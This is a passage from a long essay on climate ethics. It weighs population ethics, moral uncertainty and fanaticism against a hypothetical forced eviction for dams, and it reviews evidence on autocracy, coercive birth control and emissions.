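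### Whether adding people can be neutral

Many people who reject the total view do so because they think the number of people doesn't matter in itself. The philosopher Jan Narveson wrote in 1973 that we favour making people happy but are "neutral about making happy people". Broome calls this the intuition of neutrality. In Broome (2015), *Climate change: life and death*, he admits its appeal but argues that its simplest form is false:

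1. In world A, four people live good lives.
2. In world B, the same four are equally well off, and a fifth person has a modest life.
3. World C is like world B, except that the fifth person has a much better life.
4. If adding a person makes a world neither better nor worse, and this means that it leaves the world equally good, then B and C are both exactly as good as A.
5. So B and C are equally good.
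6. But C is plainly better than B, because it is better for the fifth person and no worse for anyone else.

Roberts (2025), in *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition*, keeps part of the intuition that adding people is neutral. On her version, adding people is neutral only if no other outcome would be better for those same people. Adding the fifth person with the modest life of B is therefore not neutral, because C was possible and would have been better for that person. This restriction blocks the argument, and it would not make the 10 million expected lives count in favour of the dams.

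Another way to defend the view that adding people is neutral is to say that worlds with different populations are hard to compare, so neither may be better even though they are not equally good. A career in music and a career in medicine may be related like this. Broome argues in *Climate Change and Population Ethics* (2022) that this makes neutrality "greedy". Suppose the first world contains a man who lives to 80. The second adds a woman with a modest life, which is neutral, so it is not worse than the first. In the third, the man lives only to 60, but the woman's life is improved by more than enough to make up for his loss. The third world is better than the second, so it is not worse than the first. Yet it differs from the first only in that the man has lost 20 years and the woman exists, so her supposedly neutral addition has cancelled out his loss.

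Climate change will shorten many lives and also change how many people are born. If the change in population is neutral in a way that can cancel out the harm of those deaths, we could no longer say that climate change is bad. Broome finds this conclusion absurd and gives up the intuition that changes in population are neutral. But he then has to say whether a larger population is better or worse, and he thinks nobody has a secure answer.

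He also rejects solving the problem by discounting, which means giving less weight to well-being the later it occurs. Discounting would make the distant future count for almost nothing, but if applied consistently to the past, it would make the thousands killed in Caesar's Gallic Wars a far greater loss than the millions killed in the two World Wars.

Broome leaves open the possibility that a happy child would make the world better but a couple has no moral responsibility to have one. The same might be true of a government deciding about the climate. If the extra lives would be good but no one has a duty to bring them about, the case for evicting people to secure them is much weaker. Broome does not develop the idea far enough to show whether it works.

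### How much climate policy depends on the answer

Broome thinks a collapse of the population could be the most important thing about climate change, even if it is very unlikely. By his rough count, the warming that scientists expect will kill about half a million people a year, or tens of millions over several decades. If there is also a one in a hundred chance, the highest he would accept, that extreme warming kills billions, that adds tens of millions of deaths on average. These deaths are terrible, but they are not vastly more numerous than the deaths governments should already expect.

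Extinction would prevent far more lives than it would end. If humanity would otherwise have lasted another 100,000 years, with billions of people in each century, trillions of people would never be born. A one-in-a-thousand risk of preventing 10 trillion lives amounts to 10 billion lives prevented in expectation, hundreds of times the expected deaths. Broome says that if Weitzman is right that catastrophe should dominate climate policy, the reason must be population collapse, and philosophers disagree about how bad that would be.

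The size of the risk matters more to this argument than Broome's illustration suggests. On Halstead's estimate of about 1 in 50,000, the expected loss of future lives is 200 million. Broome's later essay uses an estimate by Carleton and colleagues that moderate warming will cause about 1.5 million deaths a year by 2100, or 150 million if that rate lasts a century. The two losses are then about the same size, even if a life that never begins counts as much as a death. The lives that never begin would still be important, but they would not settle the question on their own.

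Arrhenius and colleagues doubt that governments need to settle the philosophy before acting. Arrhenius had proved that no theory can satisfy several attractive conditions while avoiding the repugnant conclusion, the sadistic conclusion and similar results. But different theories may still support the same policy. For example, educating girls in poor countries would improve their lives and lead many of them to have fewer children. That could slow warming and allow more people to live good lives in the long run, which is an improvement on both the total and the average view. If both views also support eliminating emissions entirely, their disagreement about how bad it would be to stop at 90 per cent makes no practical difference.

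Their other reply is that Arrhenius's proofs allow populations of unlimited size, whereas real policies affect finite ones. A government could avoid the repugnant conclusion in its original form by ranking every population it might affect by total well-being and leaving open how to rank larger ones. But Arrhenius and colleagues concede that if the largest of these populations is big enough, enough lives barely worth living can still outrank an enormous population of flourishing people. The proposal also doesn't cover person-affecting views, which matter most to the villagers.

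They also concede that no single policy may be best on every view. For the dam programme, the figures under the total and person-affecting views differ by a factor of 1,250, and a government cannot compromise between flooding a valley and leaving it alone. Agreement between the views still helps in choosing an alternative. Wind farms that avoided the same emissions without evicting anyone would be better than the dams on all three views.

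Economic modelling shows that the choice of ethical theory can have a large effect on climate policy. *Impact of population growth and population ethics on climate change mitigation policy* (Scovronick, Budolfson and colleagues, 2017) compared the United Nations' high and low population projections using Nordhaus's DICE model, which weighs the cost of cutting emissions against the damage from warming. On a version of the total view that gives less weight to later well-being, the best carbon price in 2025 was 85 per cent higher with the high projection, because warming would harm more people. By 2050 it was 120 per cent higher. When the model instead added up each period's average well-being, ignoring the number of people, the 2025 price was only 5 per cent higher.

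The two approaches also disagreed about which population was better. On the total view, the high-population future was worth nearly twice as much as the middle one, and the low-population future only 40 per cent as much. On the average view, the three were within about 1 per cent of one another, with the low-population future slightly ahead. So policies that lower birth rates to protect the climate look good on the average view and may look very bad on the total view. Later work makes the choice between these views less pressing. Budolfson and Spears (2021), in *Population Ethics and the Prospects for Fertility Policy as Climate Mitigation Policy*, concluded that such policies would do little to cut emissions, because population size changes slowly even when birth rates fall quickly.

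The 2017 model fixes population in advance and leaves out any effect of warming on births, so it does not test Broome's argument about collapse. Its results also do little to justify the dams. An 85 per cent higher carbon price would nearly double the value of avoiding 250 million tonnes of emissions. The case for evicting the villagers relies on a far larger increase, which comes entirely from counting the lives that extinction would prevent.

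### Reasons to avoid extinction without counting extra lives

Someone who rejects the total view can still think that extinction would be worse than the deaths alone. In *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, Mogensen observes that billions of people will die even if humanity survives, many of them horribly and too young. Extinction would differ in that no one would live after them.

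Johann Frick argued in 2017 that humanity, with its capacity to use language, reason about right and wrong, and appreciate art and science, has final value, meaning it is worth preserving for its own sake. Fanciullo reports that Frick compares humanity to natural wonders, great works of art and cultures. We respond properly to a great painting by preserving it, and we don't need to make as many copies as possible. On this view, each generation has a reason to ensure that humanity continues, but no reason to make the population as large as it can.

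McLaughlin doubts that this adds much to the case against climate change. Any route from warming to extinction would involve vast suffering, and the duty to prevent that suffering is far weightier. McLaughlin also worries that a list of what makes humanity valuable may reflect one culture's idea of progress, when many communities harmed by climate change have already suffered from that idea. Frick's argument also needs an account of what has to survive. The essay *'Humanity'* points out that Frick raises this question without answering it, and that people often speak of humanity as something separate from the human beings who make it up.

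Samuel Scheffler bases the importance of a human future on the interests of people alive now. In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), he imagines that everyone becomes infertile. Nobody dies early, but humanity ends when the last living person dies. Scheffler thinks that most people would lose interest in much of what they do. Cancer researchers would have little reason to continue their work, and even music or friendship might seem less worthwhile. In an extract published in Boston Review under the same title, he concludes that, in one specific sense, our own survival matters less to us than the survival of the human race. If he is right, causing extinction would wrong living people by depriving them of the chance to lead meaningful lives.

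Many people already believe that climate change threatens humanity, so McLaughlin asks whether they have reacted as Scheffler predicts. Caroline Hickman and colleagues surveyed young people in 2021 and found widespread distress, including a sense that humanity is doomed, but their anger and fear had not generally turned into complete despair. It is hard to tell whether they were grieving for a lost human future or were afraid for themselves and their families, a fear that Scheffler deliberately excludes from his infertility example. McLaughlin thinks the effect could grow if warming becomes severe and people grow more confident that extinction is coming.

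Both arguments give governments good reasons to spend money on reducing the risk of extinction, but it is much harder to use them to justify the evictions. Frick puts no number on the value of humanity's survival. For a one-in-a-million cut in risk to meet the rule of ten lives per person displaced, humanity's survival would have to be worth a trillion lives, or 125 times the number of people alive today. Frick's comparison with paintings and natural wonders gives no reason to choose so high a figure, though someone might still accept it.

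On Scheffler's argument, only the interests of living people count. Even if losing the prospect of a human future were as bad for each of them as dying, including that loss would only raise the dams' expected benefit from 8,000 lives to the equivalent of 16,000. And reducing the risk of extinction by one in a million would not make anyone's life feel more meaningful.

The villagers can also use these arguments against the dams. If cultures have value for their own sake, so does the way of life in the valley, and the reservoir would almost certainly destroy it. The people in Scheffler's example lose heart because nobody will carry on what they cared about, and an old villager may feel the same when the water covers the shrines and the grandchildren grow up in a distant town, speaking another language.

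## How to decide when unsure which moral theory is right

An official who has followed these arguments may still not know whether lives that never begin count as losses, or whether any number of them could justify driving 100,000 people out of their valley. Better climate science would not settle these questions, because they are moral ones. In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) describe a government whose members know that a carbon tax would leave people today worse off and people in the future better off, but can't decide whether to introduce it because they don't know how to weigh the two groups against each other.

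Suppose the official gives the total view a credence, or degree of belief, of 10 per cent, and a rights view that forbids the evictions 90 per cent. If certain of either view, the official would know what to do about the dams, but an unsure official needs a further rule. Elizabeth Harman and Brian Weatherson deny that such a rule exists, and hold that people ought to do what the true moral theory requires, even if they can't find out which theory that is. Greaves and Ord, in *Moral uncertainty about population axiology*, call this answer "singularly unhelpful", though its defenders reply that nothing more can be said.

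### Weighing each theory by its stakes

The rule that MacAskill and his co-authors defend is to maximise expected choiceworthiness. An option's choiceworthiness on a theory is the strength of the reasons that theory gives for choosing it. The official multiplies it by the credence in the theory, adds up the results and picks the option with the highest total. This is the expected-value calculation again, with probabilities attached to moral theories. For the dams it runs like this:

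1. On the total view, building the dams is worth 10 million lives. At 10 per cent credence, that adds 1 million.
2. On the rights view, building them is a serious wrong. Let *W* be the weight of that wrong, measured in lives. At 90 per cent credence, it subtracts 0.9 × *W*.
3. Leaving the valley alone scores zero on both views.
4. So the official should build if 1 million is greater than 0.9 × *W*, which means if *W* is less than about 1.1 million lives.

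The rights view therefore tips the decision against the dams only if each eviction is at least as bad as the loss of about 11 lives. This threshold falls quickly as the official becomes more sceptical of the total view, but it doesn't reach zero.

| Credence in the total view | Weight the wrong needs to stop the dams | Per person evicted |
|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 10 million lives | 100 lives |
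| 10 per cent | 1.1 million lives | 11 lives |
| 1 per cent | 101,000 lives | 1 life |
| 0.1 per cent | 10,000 lives | a tenth of a life |

These calculations assume that the defenders' claim about extinction risk is correct. With Ord's estimate of the climate risk and the lower emissions total, the weight needed at 10 per cent credence falls to about 139,000 lives. With Halstead's estimate, it is about 2,800 lives, or one for every 36 people evicted. Almost anyone who believes in a right not to be evicted would give the wrong more weight than that.

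The strongest reason for adopting the rule is that people already consider the stakes when they are unsure of the facts. Greaves and Ord point out that cyclists lock their bikes even when theft is unlikely, because locking them takes so little effort. MacAskill and colleagues argue that people should treat moral doubt the same way. In their example, Sophie is certain that eating an animal that is a person is wrong, but unsure whether chickens are persons. She can't tell whether her doubt is about what chickens experience, which is a factual question, or about what makes something a person, which is a moral one. It would be odd if she had to find out which it was before she could decide whether to eat chicken.

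### Whether the stakes can be compared

Measuring *W* in lives assumes that the two theories share a scale, and the result can depend entirely on how the official sets that scale. Suppose the rights view holds that evicting one person is as bad as letting 20 people die. If a death counts equally on both theories, the evictions are as bad as 2 million deaths. Nine-tenths of that is 1.8 million, more than the 1 million on the other side, so the official should refuse.

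But the theories might agree about evictions and disagree about deaths. Suppose an eviction is as bad as the loss of a tenth of a life on the total view, and the rights view gives it the same weight. Together the evictions are then only as bad as the loss of 10,000 lives, and the official should build. The rights view still holds that evicting one person is as bad as letting 20 die, but now because it gives little weight to deaths that a government merely allows.

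MacAskill and colleagues find the same choice in other disputes. Someone who stops believing that killing is worse than letting die might conclude that letting die is as bad as killing seemed before, or that killing is only as bad as letting die seemed. They think either belief can be reasonable, so an official has to divide credence between the two. The first scale fits the dam case better, since people who defend the villagers usually think eviction is worse than others suppose, and seldom think that deaths hardly matter.

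Some philosophers think comparisons of value between moral theories rarely make sense, and Broome has argued that they are almost always impossible. Tarsney (2018) argues in *Intertheoretic value comparison* that some families of theories share enough principles to allow comparisons within the family. Another option is to give every theory an equal say by rescaling each one so that the gap between its best and worst options is the same size. With only two options, building the dams then scores 0.1 and sparing the valley scores 0.9, so the villagers keep their homes. If the official instead sets the scales across every decision a government might face, the answer depends on which decisions are on the list.

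### Following the likeliest theory

An official could avoid these comparisons by acting on whichever theory seems most likely to be true. Here that is the rights view, with a 90 per cent chance, so the government leaves the valley alone.

The rule is simple, but its result depends on how the official counts theories. People who believe in rights disagree, for example, about how much good would justify an exception. If the official divides the 90 per cent equally among ten versions of the rights view, each gets 9 per cent. The total view, at 10 per cent, is then the likeliest single theory, so under the rule the government should build, although the official is still 90 per cent sure that building is wrong.

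Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman have tried to fix this by treating two theories as one only if they will never give different instructions in situations the person will face. MacAskill and colleagues reply that this makes matters worse, because almost any two versions will differ in some situation, and people would end up with a tiny credence in each. The obvious solution is to choose the option that is most likely to be permissible, whichever theory permits it. That protects the villagers however the official counts theories, since every version of the rights view forbids the dams.

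Even the repaired rule doesn't account for how wrong an option might be. MacAskill and colleagues describe Susan, who must choose between three medical treatments and thinks chimpanzee welfare is as likely to matter as not. Two treatments are each permissible on one view and extremely wrong on the other. The third is slightly wrong on both. Most people would tell Susan to choose the third, but the rule excludes it because it has no chance of being permissible.

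A rule that ignores the stakes is also risky for the villagers. It protects them only while the official's credence in the rights view is above 50 per cent. If a persuasive book lowers that credence from 51 to 49 per cent, the rule allows the government to evict them all, however grave the possible wrong.

### The moral parliament

Bostrom (2009) suggested imagining a parliament in which each moral theory has delegates in proportion to its probability. He called this a metaphor and admitted it was a little underdetermined. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, develop the idea and favour proportional chances voting, in which an option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes. A group with 10 per cent of the seats therefore has something to bargain with, which it would not have under majority rule.

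In the official's parliament, 10 of every 100 delegates represent the total view and 90 represent the rights view. If they vote, the dams have a 10 per cent chance of going ahead, which the total-view delegates value at 1 million expected lives and the others see as a 10 per cent chance of a serious wrong. Both sides could do better by agreeing on a version in which the government floods only land whose residents have consented, and pays them well. Suppose this version achieves half the cut in extinction risk. The total-view delegates would then value it at 5 million expected lives, five times as much as the vote, and nobody would be evicted by force. Wind farms that avoided nearly as much carbon dioxide would be even easier to agree on.

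The total-view delegates might also give up the dams in return for something they want more, such as money for pandemic preparation. This seems closer to how a thoughtful person settles such a conflict than either multiplying or picking one theory. But the bargain depends on what other issues the parliament is deciding. If the villagers refuse every offer and the delegates have nothing to trade, the parliament returns to a vote, with a one-in-ten chance of forced evictions. Delegates who think rights can't be bargained over may refuse to make any deals.

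### Why large populations take over

Greaves and Ord applied the first of these approaches, which multiplies credence by stakes, to uncertainty about how to value populations. One of their cases is a choice between a safe policy and one that makes the present generation slightly better off but slightly raises the risk of extinction. On a person-affecting view, the benefit of the risky policy is limited by the number of people alive and how much they gain. On the total view, the loss from the extra risk grows with the number of people who might have lived. So even if credence in the total view is very low, as long as it isn't zero, the approach favours the safe policy when the potential future population is large enough.

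They also give an example in which humanity lasts another million years, with 7 billion people in each century, so 70 trillion lives are at stake. Everyone alive gives up 0.1 per cent of their lifetime well-being, a loss equivalent to 7 million lives. This lowers the risk of extinction by one in 100,000, which saves 700 million expected lives. On the total view, the net gain is 99 times the loss on the person-affecting view. Someone who thinks the person-affecting view 99 per cent likely should therefore be almost indifferent, and anyone with slightly more credence in the total view should make the sacrifice.

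Greaves and Ord acknowledge limits to their result. Strictly, the theory that determines the choice is usually a "critical-level" view, on which an extra life improves the world only if it is better than some fixed standard. If future lives would mostly fall below that standard, the same reasoning would favour a smaller population. The calculation also assumes that both theories assign the same value to the well-being of people now alive. If each theory is given equal influence, it is much harder for one to determine the choice.

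Adopting the average view to give numbers less weight may not work. *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* proves that if there are enough people whom a decision cannot affect, such as everyone who has already died, the average view ranks options much as a critical-level view would. Adding one person to a very large population raises the average if that person's life is better than the average so far and lowers it otherwise. Adding a second person has almost the same effect, so the number of extra people still matters.

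The most important point for the villagers is that Greaves and Ord's theorem is about which outcomes are better, not whether a government may break a constraint to reach them. An official could accept that survival should rank very high and still refuse to evict anyone. But if the official is also uncertain about the constraint and puts a finite weight on breaking it, the total view can outweigh the constraint too. On Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate of a trillion trillion future people, the dams are worth a million trillion expected lives. A credence of one in a billion in the total view would be enough to approve them unless each eviction were as bad as the loss of 10,000 lives.

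Brian Hedden uses this kind of result to argue against the rule. In his example, a policy would raise the world's population from 6 to 24 billion and halve average happiness. On one natural way of comparing the theories, someone unsure between the total and average views should adopt the policy unless the total view has less than about a one in 12 billion chance of being right. Hedden thinks this is crazy. Greaves and Ord have some sympathy with readers who reject the rule because of such results, but they think the alternatives have serious problems too.

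### When an absolute ban takes over

Multiplying credence by stakes can also favour the villagers too much. MacAskill and colleagues imagine Doug, who can save ten lives by telling a lie that does slight harm. He is 99 per cent sure that he should, but he gives 1 per cent credence to an absolutist theory on which lying is wrong whatever the consequences. The natural way to express that wrongness as a number is minus infinity. One per cent of minus infinity is still minus infinity, so by this method Doug must let the ten people die.

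An official with the slightest belief in an absolute ban on forced eviction would likewise have to abandon the dams, even if the dams were certain to save everyone on Earth. But the official should also have some tiny credence in a theory on which letting humanity die out is infinitely wrong. The calculation then has no answer, because the sum of an infinite gain and an infinite loss is undefined.

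Giving absolutist theories zero credence is not a good way out. Immanuel Kant and Elizabeth Anscombe both seem to have held absolutist views, and MacAskill and colleagues think it would be arrogant to be certain that they were wrong. They suggest treating an absolutist theory as only ranking acts, without measuring how much worse one is than another. They also suggest fixing the scale so that the two theories agree on how bad a lie is, which makes saving a life only a tie-breaker for the absolutist and allows Doug to lie. They find neither idea fully satisfactory, and they note that infinite stakes cause the same problem for people who are unsure only of the facts.

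Absolute rules are also hard to apply when people are certain of the rule but unsure whether a particular act breaks it. Smith and Jackson (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, discuss a skier who is about to start an avalanche that will kill ten people. Nobody knows whether the skier means to do it, and the only way to save the ten is to shoot the skier. If an absolute ban on killing innocent people rules out shooting whenever there is any chance that the target is innocent, it forbids nearly all use of force. An absolutist could instead require a high level of certainty, say 95 per cent, that the skier is a murderer before allowing anyone to shoot.

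With two such skiers, each 96 per cent likely to be a murderer, the shooter may fire at either one. But the chance that both are murderers is only 92 per cent, so a plan to shoot both is forbidden. The dams could raise the same problem even if the government insisted on consent. Suppose the reservoir would cover 20 villages, and officials are 96 per cent sure in each case that the villagers agreed freely. Each village passes a 95 per cent test on its own, but if the cases are independent, there is a 56 per cent chance that at least one village signed under pressure.

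Tarsney offers deontologists a way to choose the level of certainty without putting a number on how bad a violation is. One option "stochastically dominates" another if it is at least as likely to reach every level of moral value and more likely to reach some. Under some typical deontological assumptions, the safe option dominates exactly when the risky one's chance of breaking a constraint exceeds a certain threshold, which is one half in the simplest case. For example, if shooting an innocent skier were as grave as letting a murderer kill ten people, the shooter should risk whichever mistake was less likely. By that test, the government may flood any one village but not all 20. Tarsney admits that this answer to accumulating risks is not entirely intuitive.

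An official who is 90 per cent sure that the evictions violate a right cannot use the same method to reject the dams if the other 10 per cent of their credence goes to the total view. Building then has a one-in-ten chance of being far better than anything the official could achieve by refusing, so refusing does not dominate building.

### Fanaticism

If the official builds the dams, the villagers are certain to lose their homes, while the chance that the dams prevent extinction and that preventing it is the right aim is one in ten million (10 per cent of one in a million). Philosophers call it fanaticism to let a tiny probability of an enormous value outweigh a near-certain good. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, the problem arises for consequentialists, their opponents and people unsure between them, since a tiny chance of breaking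 a very weighty constraint can also dominate a decision.

Even people who agree that fanaticism is wrong find it hard to say where it starts. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas describe God offering a dying person a ticket good for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket worth ten years, with a 99.9 per cent chance of working. That looks like a good trade, and so does the next one, for a hundred years at a slightly lower chance. After 50,000 trades, the ticket promises an unimaginably long life, but the chance that it works is less than one in a billion trillion, so the person will almost certainly die that night.

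Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory of how to value uncertain prospects must accept one of these:

- Reckless theories tell people to make all the trades, and so to give up any certain good for a minute chance of a large enough one.
- Timid theories tell people to stop somewhere, and so at some point to refuse a gain of any size to avoid a tiny increase in risk.
- Non-transitive theories approve each trade but not the whole series, which means denying that if one option beats a second and the second beats a third, the first beats the third.

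Francis's *Summary* gives everyday examples of timidity and recklessness. Someone who never walked to the shops for fear of being hit by a car would be unreasonably timid, while someone who borrowed £20,000 from a violent loan shark to pay for a party, expecting to win tomorrow's lottery, would be reckless. People avoid both in ordinary life because neither the probabilities nor the stakes are so extreme.

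A government could follow the same steps as the dying person. It might begin with an eviction that is certain to save millions of lives, then accept a slightly smaller chance of saving ten times as many, and continue until it was evicting people for almost no chance of saving anyone. Anyone who would approve the first eviction but not the last has to reject at least one step, even though the steps all look alike.

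Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* concludes that fanaticism is more plausible than the ways of avoiding it. Some of these ignore chances below a cut-off, so an absurdly small change in probability can reverse a decision. Others put a ceiling on the total value there can be. How much a further good matters then depends on how close the world already is to the ceiling, and so on how well people's lives went in ancient Egypt. An official who put a ceiling on value to protect the villagers might need to know about those lives before deciding whether to flood the valley.

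Others think these costs prove less than Wilkinson supposes. In *On two arguments for Fanaticism* (2021), Russell examines two other arguments for fanaticism. In one, Beckstead and Thomas object that people who avoid fanaticism must let their choices depend strangely on distant places and times. In the other, which Wilkinson calls the Indology argument, the objection is that such people fail to rank options as they already know they would if they learned more. Russell finds that the general principles behind both arguments conflict with fanaticism, although narrower versions support it. Eric Schwitzgebel, in *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool* (2024), thinks decision theory is a tool that breaks when values are huge, and that people may stop using it without being irrational. According to a *Summary* of Tarsney's more recent work, a middle position called "permissivism" allows people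 either to choose the long shot or to refuse it.

Permissivism is probably the most useful of these for the official, because it removes the argument that reason compels the government to build the dams. If reason only allows building them, that is a weak justification for forcing somebody out of a home, though it may be a good enough one for spending one's own money on a long shot.

### Citizens who disagree

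So far the official has been deciding alone, using their own credences. But a state has to justify the evictions to the villagers, who may give the total view no credence at all. Greaves and Ord mention in a footnote that their approach could also apply to a group whose members disagree, presumably by weighting each view by the share of people who hold it.

This would be a dangerous way for a state to govern. If a tenth of the citizens accepted the total view, they could have the villagers evicted against everyone else's wishes, simply because they believe more is at stake. A small sect that believed dams were infinitely wicked could block every dam. Anyone could gain influence by claiming enormous stakes, and nobody could check the claims. An election gives a citizen with extreme beliefs one vote, like everyone else, which is one reason the losers can accept the result.

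Supporters of the total view can answer that future people cannot vote and that a majority can be wrong about them. This is a fair objection to ignoring the future. A constitution can partly meet it by obliging governments to protect the climate, as Germany's does, without requiring citizens to agree on why future people matter or how many there will be.

Bargaining is the closest to ordinary politics, but the delegates in the moral parliament represent theories, not the villagers. Delegates for the rights view could agree to moderate compensation on the villagers' behalf, and the villagers could still refuse it. The rights are theirs, so only they can consent. A minister also could not decently tell them that the vote had a one-in-ten chance of going against them and that they had been unlucky.

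## Whether restricting rights is necessary or effective

An official doesn't need to resolve these moral doubts if restricting rights doesn't cut emissions, or if a milder measure cuts them just as much. Researchers have studied both possibilities in work on authoritarian rule, birth control, solar panels, carbon taxes and diplomacy.

### Democracies and autocracies

CleanTechnica (2025) reports that the political scientist Francis Fukuyama thinks an authoritarian state that wants to act on climate can do so more easily than a democracy because it does not face entrenched interest groups. China is the usual example. The Lowy Institute's *The uncomfortable success of China's climate autocracy* proposes asking which political system is actually cutting emissions.

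Emissions in China, the world's largest emitter, peaked in March 2024 and then stayed on a plateau for more than two years, according to Carbon Brief's *China's CO2 emissions fall in Q2 2026 due to plummeting oil use* (2026). Myllyvirta (2026) found in *China's quarterly CO2 falls 3% in largest drop since Covid* that they fell by 3.1 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, partly because the Hormuz crisis had reduced oil demand. But Britain has roughly halved its emissions since 1990 under elected governments, and two countries are too few to show whether restricting rights helps to cut emissions.

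Comparisons of many countries slightly favour democracy. V-Dem's *Democracy is Good for Climate Ambitions* (2021), from a Swedish institute that scores how democratic countries are, cites a finding that moving from the least to the most democratic governments raises climate commitments by 19 per cent. However, several studies have found a gap between what governments promise and what they do. V-Dem also reports that new climate policies cut national emissions by 2.43 per cent within three years where the rule of law is strong, and by only 0.27 per cent where it is weak.

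Sinha, Sedai and colleagues, in *Are Autocracies Bad for the Environment?*, compared emissions in democracies and autocracies using data from 150 countries. Rich countries are more often democratic and also emit more, so a simple comparison would mislead. The researchers therefore used regional waves of democratisation, which can push a country towards democracy for reasons unrelated to its own emissions. When income per person rises by $1,000, democracies emit 80 kilograms less carbon dioxide per person than autocracies do. The gap was statistically significant only in 2000 and 2010, and before the 1990s it was slightly reversed.

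Bernauer and Böhmelt (2025), in *Does democratic backsliding undermine climate policy?*, studied 160 countries from 1991 to 2022. They identified those whose score on V-Dem's index of electoral democracy had fallen by at least a tenth of the scale, and estimated what their policies and emissions would have been without the decline. In their main estimates, emissions were about half a per cent higher than they would otherwise have been and the number of climate policies about 2 per cent higher, but neither difference is distinguishable from zero. They warn that their count includes the policies governments adopt but not those they weaken or dismantle. The results don't support the idea that a government could lower emissions by making a country less democratic, though they don't show that less democracy raises emissions either.

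Autocracies also differ greatly. In *The Fossil-Fueled Roots of Climate Inaction in Authoritarian Regimes*, Kakenmaster compared 108 countries under authoritarian rule between 1990 and 2021. Where the ruler faced few checks, an extra $1,000 of oil and gas income per person raised emissions by 0.483 tonnes per person. Where a legislature or other bodies could investigate the ruler, the rise was 0.125 tonnes. In Kuwait in 2009, for instance, members of parliament forced the cancellation of multibillion-dollar contracts to expand oil refining because they suspected misuse of public money, not because they wanted to protect the climate. Concentrating power in one office would remove this kind of check.

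Rulers without a free press or independent campaigners also find it hard to learn whether people are obeying them. In *Can Autocracy Handle Climate Change?*, Shen accepts that an autocracy that cares about the climate can make policy quickly, but argues that it may have more trouble enforcing it. Democracies get warnings from citizens and campaign groups, whereas China has to send inspectors. Its first wave of central environmental inspections penalised 29,000 enterprises and detained 1,527 people. Even so, contractors in its national carbon market knowingly helped fabricate emissions data. Shen thinks a country's level of development matters more than its type of government in determining whether enforcement cuts emissions.

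In *Resisting the Authoritarian Temptation*, published in the January issue of the *Journal of Democracy*, Lazar and Wallace (2025) argued that authoritarian governments had done worse on climate than democracies. They were criticizing Mittiga's case for emergency climate powers, and noted that Mittiga had cited four studies with that finding in a footnote. They also objected that emergency powers are for dangers that are sudden and temporary as well as urgent. Legislatures have had decades to pass climate laws, so Lazar and Wallace think a government that bypasses them is rejecting democracy because it dislikes the result.

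Mittiga (2025) replied in *How to Confront No Ordinary Danger* with the example of an asteroid that will probably strike at the end of the century unless governments act together for decades. Mittiga thinks this would be an emergency even though the danger is neither sudden nor brief. The example is persuasive on that point, but it doesn't show that governments would need to suspend anyone's rights to deflect the asteroid.

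Mittiga denied ever claiming that autocracies do better, and conceded that no study shows a clear advantage for any type of regime. He now puts his hopes in disruptive protest and in citizens' assemblies with legal authority. If he is right about the evidence, a minister cannot claim that emergency powers would cut emissions faster, yet Mittiga's own conditions for using them require a reasonable chance of success.

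In *Uma estranha defesa da governança democrática*, the political philosopher Elisabeth Ellis (2025) rejects the choice between existing democracies and authoritarian rule. Ellis imagines a hundred people who represent everyone affected by international aviation. Ninety-six took no international flight in the past year, and one frequent flyer caused more than half the passengers' emissions. Ellis doubts that the flyer could persuade the other 99 to accept the present arrangements, and concludes that climate policy needs to become more democratic.

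Hafner-Burton, Mildenberger and colleagues (2025) observed in *Confronting Our Common Enemy* that fossil-fuel interests can capture both democratic and authoritarian governments, sometimes to similar degrees. Thea Riofrancos made the contribution most favourable to strong states. According to Wallace's *Can democracy solve the climate crisis?* (2025), she suggested that the long-term planning behind China's energy transition may be hard to reconcile with electoral cycles.

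However, a government can carry out a national plan or pass strict carbon laws without detaining people who object. France built most of its nuclear power stations within about 15 years of a 1974 decision, and held elections throughout. Its government adopted the plan without a parliamentary debate, so the example is better evidence that repression is unnecessary than that public deliberation works. Heidelberg University's *Ambitious Climate Policy Ensures Reduction of CO2 Emissions* (2026) describes research in which the countries with the largest and strictest sets of climate policies cut emissions most effectively.

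### Limiting births

Governments have already restricted the right to have children on a vast scale in the name of scarce resources. In the 1960s and 1970s many Western experts feared that population growth would bring famine, and Paul and Anne Ehrlich's *The Population Bomb* (1968) popularised this fear. International lenders and donors encouraged India to lower its birth rate. In June 1975 the prime minister, Indira Gandhi, declared a state of emergency, suspended civil liberties and jailed her opponents. Her son Sanjay, who held no public office, pressed officials to sterilise as many people as they could.

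The states set quotas and passed them down. Teachers and clerks could lose pay if they failed to bring in enough people, and some officials withheld food rations, licences or housing from couples who refused. Doctors carried out about 2.7 million sterilisations in the year to March 1976 and 8.3 million in the next. The Shah Commission, which later investigated the Emergency, recorded 1,774 deaths linked to the operations and 548 complaints that unmarried people had been sterilised.

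India's birth rate fell from about 35 per 1,000 people in 1975 to 33 in 1977, then returned to nearly 34 by 1981. Many of the men sterilised to fill quotas were older or already had all the children they wanted, so the operations prevented fewer births than the totals suggest. The campaign contributed to Gandhi's defeat in the March 1977 election, and sterilisations fell below a million the following year. About three-quarters of the operations in 1976–77 were vasectomies, a method that Indian couples have largely avoided since. Coercion made people afraid of family planning, which weakened the voluntary programme that might have lowered births further.

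China's one-child policy, which began around 1980, was more thorough and lasted 35 years. In 1983 alone, doctors performed about 14 million abortions and 21 million sterilisations, many of them forced. At the Copenhagen climate summit in December 2009, Zhao Baige, a senior family-planning official, presented the policy as having helped the climate. China Daily reported that Zhao credited it with 400 million fewer births and 18 million tonnes less carbon dioxide a year.

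The two numbers are inconsistent, because they imply that each missing person would have emitted 45 kilograms a year, when the average person in China then emitted more than five tonnes. Having 400 million fewer people would have saved about 2 billion tonnes a year, eight times the dams' lifetime saving. The claim therefore depends on how many births the policy prevented. Chinese women had on average almost six children in 1970 and fewer than three by 1979, before the one-child rule. Martin Whyte, Wang Feng and Yong Cai argued in 2015 that the estimate of 400 million does not account for how far births would have fallen as people grew richer, as they did in Thailand and South Korea. The fall in the 1970s was not all voluntary, because part of it came under an earlier campaign that put heavy pressure on couples.

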